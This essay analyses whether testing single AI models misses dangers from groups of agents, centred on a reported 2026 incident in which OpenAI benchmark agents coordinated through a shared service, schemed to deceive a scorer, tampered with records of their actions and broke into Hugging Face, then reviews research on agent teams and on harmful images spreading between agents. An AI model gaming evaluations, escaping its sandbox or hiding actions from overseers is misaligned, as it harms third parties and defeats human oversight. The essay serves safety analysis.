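In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack without authorisation. The incident is a good test of the reply because the agents were in contact with one another when they did the harm, and they used cyber offence, the ability that OpenAI's thresholds cover best.

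Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report, after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making errors and warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

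### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, although nobody intended this. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

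Agents that were stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software service they all shared. On the evening of 8 July, one of them began using the service as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved.

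Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the benchmark. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and disqualify them for cheating. So they started several large projects to deceive it, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

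OpenAI gives a simpler motive: the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The two accounts overlap. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for roughly 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30, according to these labels, which the investigators had no time to check carefully. In both accounts, the agents wanted a good test result, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect.

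The agents also divided up the work. The board's founder was running short of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. While this second agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. It appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. The agents developed conventions for claiming jobs, pausing them and vetoing plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

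The agents often coordinated badly. One announced a risky plan and waited about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Others overwrote each other's work.

On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got data out of a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, a different agent became the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines, and it later coordinated much of the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part.

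OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its servers, collected passwords and keys to many of its internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from access to one worker to control across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also broke into a workspace that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. They tried to change Hugging Face's own code, but no change reached a live product.

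Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

### How far this was from severe harm

Neither report mentions any deaths or injuries, or estimates the financial cost. Nothing in either report suggests a loss as large as $1 billion, and even that would be at most half a percent of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The incident therefore can't refute the strong reading of the reply.

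The damage was limited partly because the agents had no reason to cause more. One agent had a key that would have let it delete or reboot Hugging Face's running machines. It cited "huge ethical risks" in its reasoning and left the machines alone, but kept using stolen access for other things. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real person from a compromised account because it considered this social engineering. A group with the same skills and a destructive goal could have done far more harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, and says organisations should treat this as a credible near-term threat. Axios describes the fear that a swarm of agents could attack banks, hospitals or utilities faster than human hackers could. We can only guess whether such an attack could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and one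 break-in at a software company provides little evidence either way.

### Evidence for the necessity premise

The agents in this attack were not the weak agents that the necessity premise is about. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High for cyber offence.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol powered only about 5% of the agents involved. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report gives no rating for this model. OpenAI's first public statement, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, called it "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, while the later technical report says only that the two are comparable in scale. Scale is an imperfect guide to ability, but agents running on the internal model found several previously unknown flaws in software that real companies depend on, so it would be surprising if the model fell below High.

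The attack is consistent with the necessity premise but can't prove it. The premise is that weak agents could not have done what these capable agents did, and nobody has tested that by repeating the events with weak agents.

Another of OpenAI's findings could support the reply. The company attributes the principal chain of compromise at Hugging Face to one instance, or running copy, of the internal model. If that copy did most of the important work, the other 700 or so agents may have added little, and the danger lay in the ability of a single model, which thresholds measure.

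The detailed record makes this harder to accept at face value. In the account by Wijk and colleagues, one agent obtained the login details and the first data, and another ran the first commands. OpenAI's own chronology also describes separate agents repeating, testing and extending each other's methods. One instance may well have carried out more of the decisive steps than any other, but it had access to many discoveries that other agents had posted on a board.

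### What the agents gained from each other

The internal model's training may matter as much as its skill at hacking. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration with other agents, among other abilities. In such training, agents receive an official tool for exchanging messages and learn that working together helps. OpenAI believes the habit then spread to situations where agents didn't have the tool. When it reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing other agents data they weren't supposed to have, had risen sharply.

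Persistence also contributed, because the longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to explore its surroundings and end up on the message board. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for collaboration or persistence, though its research category of long-range autonomy comes closest.

We can't tell how much difference this training made. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the board, and they account for about a tenth of the larger set of transcripts that the investigators received. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which model's agents were more likely to join without knowing how many agents the company launched on each model.

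Once the board existed, an agent could use an ability it had not itself demonstrated. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a Hugging Face credential from the board and used it to read protected data. Another repeated a method that agents had already developed to run commands on a different Hugging Face worker. Neither had to make the original discovery, which is usually the hard part. However, both ran on a model rated High, so they were not weak agents borrowing dangerous skills.

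Agents also used discoveries made by earlier agents. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in an OpenAI system and used it to regain administrator access to that system. A test of this model in a clean environment would have measured whether it could get such access from scratch, but in this case it built on the earlier agents' work. OpenAI treats this episode as separate from the compromise of Hugging Face.

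OpenAI draws a similar lesson for people who defend computer networks. It warns that agents can combine flaws, passwords and permissions into attack routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". OpenAI applies this only to weaknesses in the systems under attack, but it seems natural to extend it to the attackers' abilities. Many agents that each have only some of the skills needed for an attack might be able to carry it out together.

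### Whether one agent could have done the same

Wijk and colleagues say that the group reached several milestones that "even very long-lived agents of a similar capability level" probably could not have reached alone. This is the most direct evidence that interaction added something. Nearly all of the milestones belong to the projects for cheating the scorer. For example, the agents built altered versions of the test programs, collected information about how the scoring worked and developed tools to tamper with records of their own actions. The list also includes shared infrastructure and, near the end, administrator access to a service inside OpenAI. It does not include the break-in at Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues don't say whether a single agent could have managed that.

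They also qualify the claim in a footnote, writing that it is hard to know how difficult some of the milestones were without further experiments. The agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period investigated, and it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

Part of the claim doesn't depend on judging difficulty. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never see what the scorer does next. With the board, an agent could arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped. Many agents prepared such experiments, and a few succeeded. A lone agent, however skilled, couldn't have learned anything this way because it would no longer have been running to read the result. Agents also risked wrecking their own tasks to find out whether a trick worked, which would have been close to pointless if no other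 agent could use the answer.

The agents had this ability only as a group, so no test of a single agent would have found it. It let them learn about a scorer, which is a long way from being able to cause mass casualties, but the same mechanism applies beyond scorers. Any defence that works by shutting out an intruder after one mistake depends on that intruder being unable to tell the next one what went wrong.

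### A stylised example of shared steps

An invented example, much simpler than anything that happened in July, shows how much difference sharing alone could make. Suppose a task has five steps that must be done in order. An agent gets one attempt at each step, has a 20% chance of solving it, and must stop if it fails.

An agent working alone completes the task with probability

0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032

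or about 0.03%. If 100 agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one of them completes it is

1 − (1 − 0.00032)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. Now suppose that the 100 agents can share results, and that 20 of them work on each step. The group fails a step only if all 20 agents fail it, which has a probability of 0.8<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.2%. The chance that the group gets through all five steps is

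(1 − 0.8<sup>20</sup>)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.94

or about 94%.

The agents in the group are no more capable than the isolated ones, and they make fewer attempts: at most 100, compared with an average of about 125 for the isolated agents, 80 of which typically fail at the first step. The group does better because when one agent fails, another continues from the progress already made, whereas an isolated agent's progress is lost.

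Testers often run a model many times to see whether it ever succeeds, but here that would probably not reveal the danger. In 100 independent runs, they would have a 97% chance of seeing no success, and they would need about 9,000 runs for a 94% chance of seeing one. Every run starts again from the first step, so a single agent still has to get lucky five times in a row.

Giving credit for partial progress would help only a little. Of 100 runs, about 20 would get past the first step and four past the second. On average fewer than one would attempt the fourth, so the testers would learn almost nothing about the last two steps. If they knew the steps in advance, they could solve this by starting some runs in the middle of the task, with the earlier steps already done, and then calculating what a group could achieve.

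The example assumes that every attempt is independent, which favours the group. Twenty copies of the same model are likely to have the same blind spots. In the extreme case, they all fail or all succeed together, so 20 copies are no better than one and the chance falls back to 0.03%. The chance for real agents presumably lies between that and the figure for independent attempts. The group must also recognise a correct result and pass it on, which the agents in July sometimes did badly. They drew confident conclusions from a few observations and acted on predictions that turned out to be false.

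A more basic objection is that one agent that could make 20 attempts at every step, and keep its progress, would also succeed 94% of the time. Testers may therefore not need groups at all, and could give a single agent a much larger budget. OpenAI already does something like this. In the July tests, it let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products allow. A long run by one agent might be a reasonable substitute for a group in many tasks. It would fail in those where an agent gets only one chance, such as the experiments on the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues suspect that it would also have failed for their other milestones.

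### Whether the models had reached Critical

Four days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that several AI safety experts thought the hack appeared to show that OpenAI's models had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires a halt to development. If they were right, OpenAI did not notice that a model had reached that level until after the model had attacked another company, which would be strong evidence against the measurement premise.

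In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would take the matter to its safety committees under the framework once its review was complete. On 7 August, it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical. It also said that Astra, the upcoming model for which it couldn't rule out Critical, was not involved in the attack. This answers the critics about GPT-5.6 Sol, but the statement doesn't mention the internal research model, which powered nearly all the agents.

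The critics' case for that model looks fairly strong on the framework's wording alone, since a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal, is enough for a Critical rating. OpenAI itself concludes from the incident that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", and the agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. But the framework rates a single model, while OpenAI's conclusion is about agents working together. A skilled human team can do things that none of its members could do alone, and we wouldn't normally rate each member by what the team achieved.

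The attack weakens the reply's measurement premise whether or not the instance that carried out the main chain of compromise depended on the rest of the group. If it acted largely by itself, the model was close to Critical, and OpenAI hadn't established this before the attack. If it depended on the group, a lower rating may be correct for the model but still understate what hundreds of copies can do together, which the tests didn't measure.

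The timing is somewhat understandable, since OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how capable the internal model was and could hardly have known beforehand. Testing usually comes before the danger because the danger comes from release, but here the model used its capabilities during the test itself.

OpenAI eventually acted much as a Critical rating would have required. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model and of others derived from it. But it did so in response to the attack and what it had learned from it, 12 days after the agents had lost their access to Hugging Face.

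### Safeguards that were switched off

GPT-5.6 Sol had already crossed a threshold, so according to the safeguard premise, protections should have kept its ability from contributing to harm. For customers, OpenAI ran classifiers that block dangerous requests about hacking, gave the model standing instructions to stay within bounds, and offered a review system in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers and left out the other two protections, because the tests were meant to show the most that a model could do.

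The incident therefore shows a conflict between two of the reply's premises, but it doesn't show that these safeguards fail when agents interact. To measure a dangerous ability properly, testers have to remove the safeguards that hide it, and until they restore them, safety depends entirely on how well the test is contained. OpenAI's framework requires some protections before large-scale internal use of a High model, but it is unclear whether running tens of thousands of agents in a test counts as such use.

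OpenAI has since tried to estimate what the missing safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that customers get. If agents had also joined the message board a hundred times less often, there would have been about 12 of them instead of 1,200. Twelve agents scattered among tens of thousands might never have found each other. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that safeguards on individual agents could sharply limit interaction risks by leaving too few willing agents to form a group.

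An agent's willingness to take part in an attack may depend on what other agents are doing. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds. Wijk and colleagues quote one that overcame its doubts with the words "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." When agents wondered whether something was allowed, they sometimes asked on the board. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. OpenAI's experiments measured how a model behaves with better instructions, but its report doesn't say whether other agents were urging the model on at the time.

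The evidence for the review system is more relevant because OpenAI ran it on records from the attack itself, including messages from other agents. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning agents write out as they work, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own systems, made in hindsight. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, though they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions.

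On 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack began, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using a shared service as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Early in July, the agents' activity brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at that point that the agents were communicating with each other, or why this mattered.

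A cyber threshold gave OpenAI little reason to test how its agents interact, because it describes what a model can do to a computer system and does not cover agents leaving each other notes. OpenAI now plans to expand its tests of these interactions. It is also drawing up rules under which unauthorised coordination between agents would trigger an escalation, regardless of the underlying model's rating.

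## A million-step task done by a small model

The attack on Hugging Face leaves open whether a group can have an ability that no member shows when tested alone. A controlled experiment comes closer to answering this. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used many copies of a small, cheap model to complete a very long task without a mistake. One copy working alone would almost certainly have failed. If the same can happen with a dangerous task, the measurement premise is doubtful, because a developer that tested the model alone would record a failure.

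### One move per agent

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *D* disks takes at least 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. In this experiment, one wrong move counted as failure.

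Language models do surprisingly badly at this. Meyerson and colleagues report that leading models usually manage five or six disks, and six take only 63 moves, but that their success rate falls to zero with more disks. The models tend to have a working method, but they become less reliable as the record of their earlier moves gets longer.

The researchers' system, MAKER, therefore assigns each agent a single move. The agent receives the rules, the method, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the new position. Ordinary software passes both to the next agent. These are barely agents in the usual sense, since each one answers a question and stops, and only the system as a whole pursues a goal over many steps.

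Several agents propose each move independently, and the software accepts the first answer to get three votes more than any other. It also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, since these often come from confused reasoning. In one very long answer, the model misjudged which disks it could move and kept repeating the same reasoning.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of single moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. When its answers were short, roughly one in a thousand was wrong. More advanced reasoning models were not much more accurate at single moves, and using one would have cost thousands of dollars more. The full run took more than three million calls to the model, with at least three answers for every move, and completed every move correctly.

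### How the votes add up

The researchers give a formula for the chance of completing the whole task. In it, *p* is the chance that one agent proposes the right move, *k* is the lead in votes that an answer needs, and *s* is the number of moves. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same answer instead of being split.

For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by *k*, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong answer wins by *k*. The first is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely as the second, so these are the odds that the vote picks the right move. To complete the task, the vote must pick the right move *s* times in a row, which has a probability of

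*P* = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>−*s*</sup>

The published formula also allows for agents that make several moves at once. With one move per agent, it reduces to this.

Take a model that gets 1% of moves wrong, which is about ten times worse than GPT-4.1 mini. One agent working alone has a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 moves. Its chance of getting through all 1,048,575 is a decimal point followed by more than 4,500 zeros. Voting changes this as follows:

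| Lead needed | Chance that the vote picks a wrong move | Wrong moves expected in the whole task | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer but takes only about one more answer per move. Increasing the chance of success from 34% to 99% therefore takes about a third more answers. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of three already gives a 99.9% chance of success, which fits the lead that Meyerson and colleagues chose. Even a model that was wrong one time in ten would have a 98% chance with a lead of eight, using about ten votes per move.

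Splitting the task matters as much as voting. If each agent had to produce 1,000 moves at a time, an agent with a 1% error rate per move would get all of them right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the system would use nearly all its budget on useless answers.

As in the earlier five-step example, a developer learns little from testing the full task. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong and one that gets 40% wrong would both score zero, although the better one needs only a four-vote lead to succeed. Meyerson and colleagues instead planned their run by testing single moves and applying the formula.

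So the measurement premise can still hold after an experiment like this, provided that testers know how to split the task. OpenAI partly meets this condition by writing questions for each stage of making a biological weapon. But an attacker may find a different way to split the task, perhaps long after the tests.

### What the voting relied on

Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test execution separately from insight, so the agents didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Their instructions were to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, unless the previous move had done so, in which case they were to make the only legal move that left that disk in place. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), by the Cognizant laboratory behind the system, describes it as carrying out "a known plan".

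This help was smaller than it sounds, because models usually suggest the same method when nobody supplies one. A more serious limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. The experiment showed that a group of models can do something one model can't, but it didn't give anyone a new ability.

The puzzle was also unusually easy to divide. The positions of all the disks fit into three short lists, which give an agent everything it needs. Most dangerous projects are harder to divide. An attacker inside a computer network has to keep track of what it has tried, which passwords it has found and how the defenders are reacting. If one agent leaves something important out of its notes, the next may go wrong despite careful voting.

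Voting also adds no new insight, because it only amplifies the answer that a model already tends to give. If one agent in a thousand has a brilliant idea, the others will outvote it. If a model proposes the right step 40% of the time and the same wrong step otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right step only 23% of the time, and a lead of ten less than 2% of the time, so more agents make the group worse.

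It would be different if the agents could recognise a good idea. Agents can easily test whether a stolen password works, so a group can benefit from one member's discovery, as the agents did in July 2026. It is much harder to tell whether a design for a new pathogen would work, at least without a laboratory. I expect groups of weak agents to gain more in areas where ideas are easy to check, which includes a good deal of hacking.

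The formula also assumes that agents make their mistakes independently. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the published examples of the two wrong answers for that move, the model misread the position in the same way, taking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The right answer eventually won, but if the model had misread that position more than half the time, voting would probably have confirmed the mistake, and one such position in a million is enough to ruin the task.

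Meyerson and colleagues have also tried letting agents split a task themselves. In preliminary experiments on multiplication, agents voted on how to divide each problem and on the answers. With enough votes, they multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time. Long multiplication is a familiar procedure, though, so these experiments don't show that agents can find a plan that nobody knows.

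These limits support the reply for abilities that depend on rare knowledge, such as designing novel biological weapons. They are less reassuring for abilities that consist of following a known procedure for a long time without error, which is a large part of autonomy.

### Teams with a fixed budget

The puzzle was close to ideal for a group. The best evidence on more ordinary work comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some they debated, and in some a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked it. A hybrid design combined a coordinator with direct discussion.

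Teams did best on financial analysis, which is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Single agents succeeded at 35% of the tasks on average, and teams with a coordinator at 63%, a relative gain of 81%. Google's models went from 28% alone to 74% in a team. If a capability threshold required success at half of these tasks, they would reach it only when tested as a team.

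On a planning benchmark set in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%. The tasks are short chains of steps, each dependent on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials into place and craft the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages. Across all six benchmarks and team designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

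Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Teams whose members worked separately had an error amplification of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The separate agents' teams failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, so the 17.2 doesn't mean that those teams failed 17 times as many tasks. The software joined the separate agents' answers together without comparing them, so the figures aren't evidence against voting either.

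The study offers the best evidence that the base model still constrains the group. Stronger models did better in every design. A single agent's score on a task was also one of the few predictors of performance that held up under the researchers' stricter statistical checks. In teams with a coordinator, mixing strong and weak models lowered scores by about 13 percentage points on average compared with using only the strong model. In mixed teams that debated, the small gains came largely from the stronger member. If this pattern holds for dangerous abilities, a developer that knows the strongest model's capabilities already knows much of what a team could do.

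However, teams tended to help most where single agents were weak. Once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents usually lowered performance. This is a problem for the measurement premise, because the low scores that would normally reassure a developer leave the most room for a team to do better.

The fixed budget also limits what we can learn about danger from the study. Kim and colleagues asked whether a team makes better use of the same computing power, so adding agents left less for each one. An attacker cares about the most a team can do, and may be willing to spend much more. Meyerson and colleagues got their result by generating three or more answers for every move. Both the puzzle and the Minecraft tasks are sequential, so a chain of dependent steps isn't a barrier in itself. A team's success depends on whether each agent can hand over everything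 the next one needs, and on whether there is money to check each step.

Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar limit in software development, where the computing cost per agent was lowest in teams of about eight and rose in larger ones. Neither result shows what hundreds of agents can do, particularly if their developer has trained them to work together.

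### General intelligence from a patchwork of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a much broader claim about what groups of agents could achieve. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that are each less than generally intelligent. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Agents would pass each task to whichever agent had the right skill or tool, and break up tasks that were too hard for any one of them.

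The argument is partly economic. A model that can do everything is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will prefer cheaper specialists and pay for software that directs work to the right one. Common communication standards make it easier to connect agents. On this view, the resulting network could become generally intelligent gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced better software for dividing up the work. In the sudden case, no individual model would have changed, so there would be no new model to test.

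Tomašev and colleagues again use a financial report as their main example. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts figures from the documents, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth combines the results. They say the group has an ability that no member has.

That is true of the agents, but perhaps not of the models they run on. An agent may be unable to analyse figures only because nobody has let it run code. The same model with all the tools could probably write the report by itself, at least some of the time. The single agents in Kim's experiments succeeded at about a third of similar tasks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already try to test models with good tools and scaffolding, so they would detect many such abilities. The hypothesis is a greater problem for the reply if the specialists have learned different things.

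Hammond and colleagues give a hypothetical of this sort, in which someone combines narrow chemistry systems that are dangerous only together. The makers of such systems may have no safety framework, and a general test of autonomy or hacking would find little in any of them. This is a plausible counterexample to the necessity premise, though nobody has shown that it would work. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) reports a tested example of misuse that combines two individually safe models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B.

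The patchwork hypothesis is also mostly conceptual. Tomašev and colleagues say it concerns a future network rather than today's agents. They based it partly on the unevenness of single models, most of which could not then complete software tasks that take people three hours. The best models can now complete much longer tasks. If single models keep becoming more general, a network may never become generally intelligent before its best member does.

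### Ten thousand agents on a mathematics problem

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve, in a few days, a famous mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At first sight, the reply seems unable to explain this result, because it suggests that the number of agents alone produced an ability.

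Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who speaks for this work, instead gave most of the credit to the unreleased model that the agents ran on, adding "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". He said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried the smaller run because such runs are expensive. His view supports the reply, but without that run it is an informed guess by someone with an interest in how people see the model.

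Other evidence suggests that the main benefit of large groups is speed. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol get in each other's way. He uses a parameter from economics, λ, which equals 1 if a task divides perfectly and is lower if extra workers repeat each other's work or obstruct each other. In the usual form of this model, *n* workers achieve as much as *n*<sup>λ</sup> workers who don't interfere with each other. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7, so 10,000 agents would achieve as much as 100 to about 630 working without interference.

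If this is right, a long test of a small team could often replace a short test of a huge one. But Understanding AI describes a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams beat single agents on certain benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team ever succeeded. It is unclear how far these few examples generalise, though the teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

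Brown also said that getting models to work together was very hard, because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and messages from other agents disrupted them. The models in Kim's study date from 2025 or before. Some of the losses Kim and colleagues found may therefore reflect a lack of training in teamwork, and could shrink as developers add it.

### Testing a model as part of a team

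Defenders of the reply can respond by changing the test. A developer could let a team of copies of a new model exchange messages and share files, and see whether the team reaches a capability threshold. The threshold would stay the same, but the developer would apply it to the best result from either one agent or a team. This also addresses part of the worry of Goemans and colleagues that abilities increasingly come from what people build around a model.

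At least one developer, Anthropic, has begun to measure how groups of agents perform. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, includes these results along with a description of the model's abilities and risks. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10, and adding more helped much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

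These results make team tests look practical, since a group of 10 with a generous deadline might reveal most of what a group of 100 could do. But they measure how performance changes with the number of agents, not whether a team crosses a threshold for cyber offence or biological weapons. For that, a developer would have to run its dangerous capability tests on teams and state in its framework that a team's result counts.

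Such tests would also have to include other companies' models. With 20 widely available models, there are about 6.9 million possible teams of nine if a team can include the same model more than once, even before anyone decides how the agents should communicate. Developers could narrow this down by testing a new model with the strongest partners available, and Kim's results suggest that this would cover a lot. It would be less useful for narrow specialists, which might look unimpressive on general benchmarks but supply the one skill that a team lacks.

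The results would also go out of date. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, because any new release could create new risks in combination with it. New software for organising agents could do the same. A developer can repeat its tests every few months, but it can't easily withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

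Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring the network of agents. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. This would be more direct than guessing at combinations in advance, but it would require access to traffic between many companies' agents and would detect an ability only once a group had begun to use it.

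Even in a very thorough team test, developers would give the agents a common task and measure how well they did it. But agents that meet on the open internet have different owners and instructions, and may harm one another without achieving anything together. We can learn little from a good teamwork score about how easily one agent can mislead another.

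## Harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent

An agent that misleads another does more damage if the second agent goes on to mislead a third. Computer worms have spread from machine to machine for decades by exploiting software flaws. A harmful instruction could spread among AI agents just because each agent reads it, obeys it and passes it on, which even a weak agent can do. If an instruction that spread this way caused severe harm, the necessity premise would be false.

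### A simulated outbreak among a million agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated populations of up to a million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that processes images and text. Each agent had a role, a record of its recent chats and an album of images. In every round, the software paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the image in its own album.

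The researchers altered one image so that agents holding it tended to choose it and then produce a specific harmful text. They put it into some agents' albums at the start and didn't intervene again. In the largest simulation, almost all of the million agents had produced the harmful text after 27 to 31 rounds.

That simulation started with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. The researchers' formula implies that starting with one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds if every contact passed the image on. In their simulations with 256 agents, the image started with one agent and still reached nearly all of them.

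The setup helped the image spread, because agents automatically saved whatever their partners showed them. Gu and colleagues also tried ordinary written instructions in place of the image, and these affected no agents. The harmful output was only text. In one test, this was a command for a function to "purge" humans, but the function was a placeholder.

### When a spread dies out

The researchers describe the spread with an equation like those for infectious diseases. In it, *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, *β* is the chance that a carrier passes the image on when it questions an agent that doesn't have the image, and *γ* is the chance that a carrier loses the image in any one round. In the simulation, carriers lost the image when newer images pushed it out of a full album.

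With *N* agents, there are *N*/2 chats in each round. The chance that the agent asking has the image and the agent answering doesn't is *c*(1 − *c*), so a round adds (*N*/2) × *βc*(1 − *c*) carriers on average. It also removes *γcN*. Dividing by *N* gives the rate at which the share changes:

d*c*/d*t* = *βc*(1 − *c*)/2 − *γc*

The first term is small at the start, when few agents can pass the image on, and becomes small again if nearly every agent has it.

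At the beginning, 1 − *c* is close to 1, so the right-hand side is about (*β*/2 − *γ*)*c*. The share therefore grows if *β* is greater than 2*γ*, and the image dies out otherwise. An agent asks the question in half of its chats, so early on a carrier passes the image to about *β*/2 others per round. It keeps the image for 1/*γ* rounds on average, so it passes the image to about *β*/(2*γ*) others before losing it. The image spreads only if this number is greater than 1. If it does spread, the share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, where the two terms cancel out.

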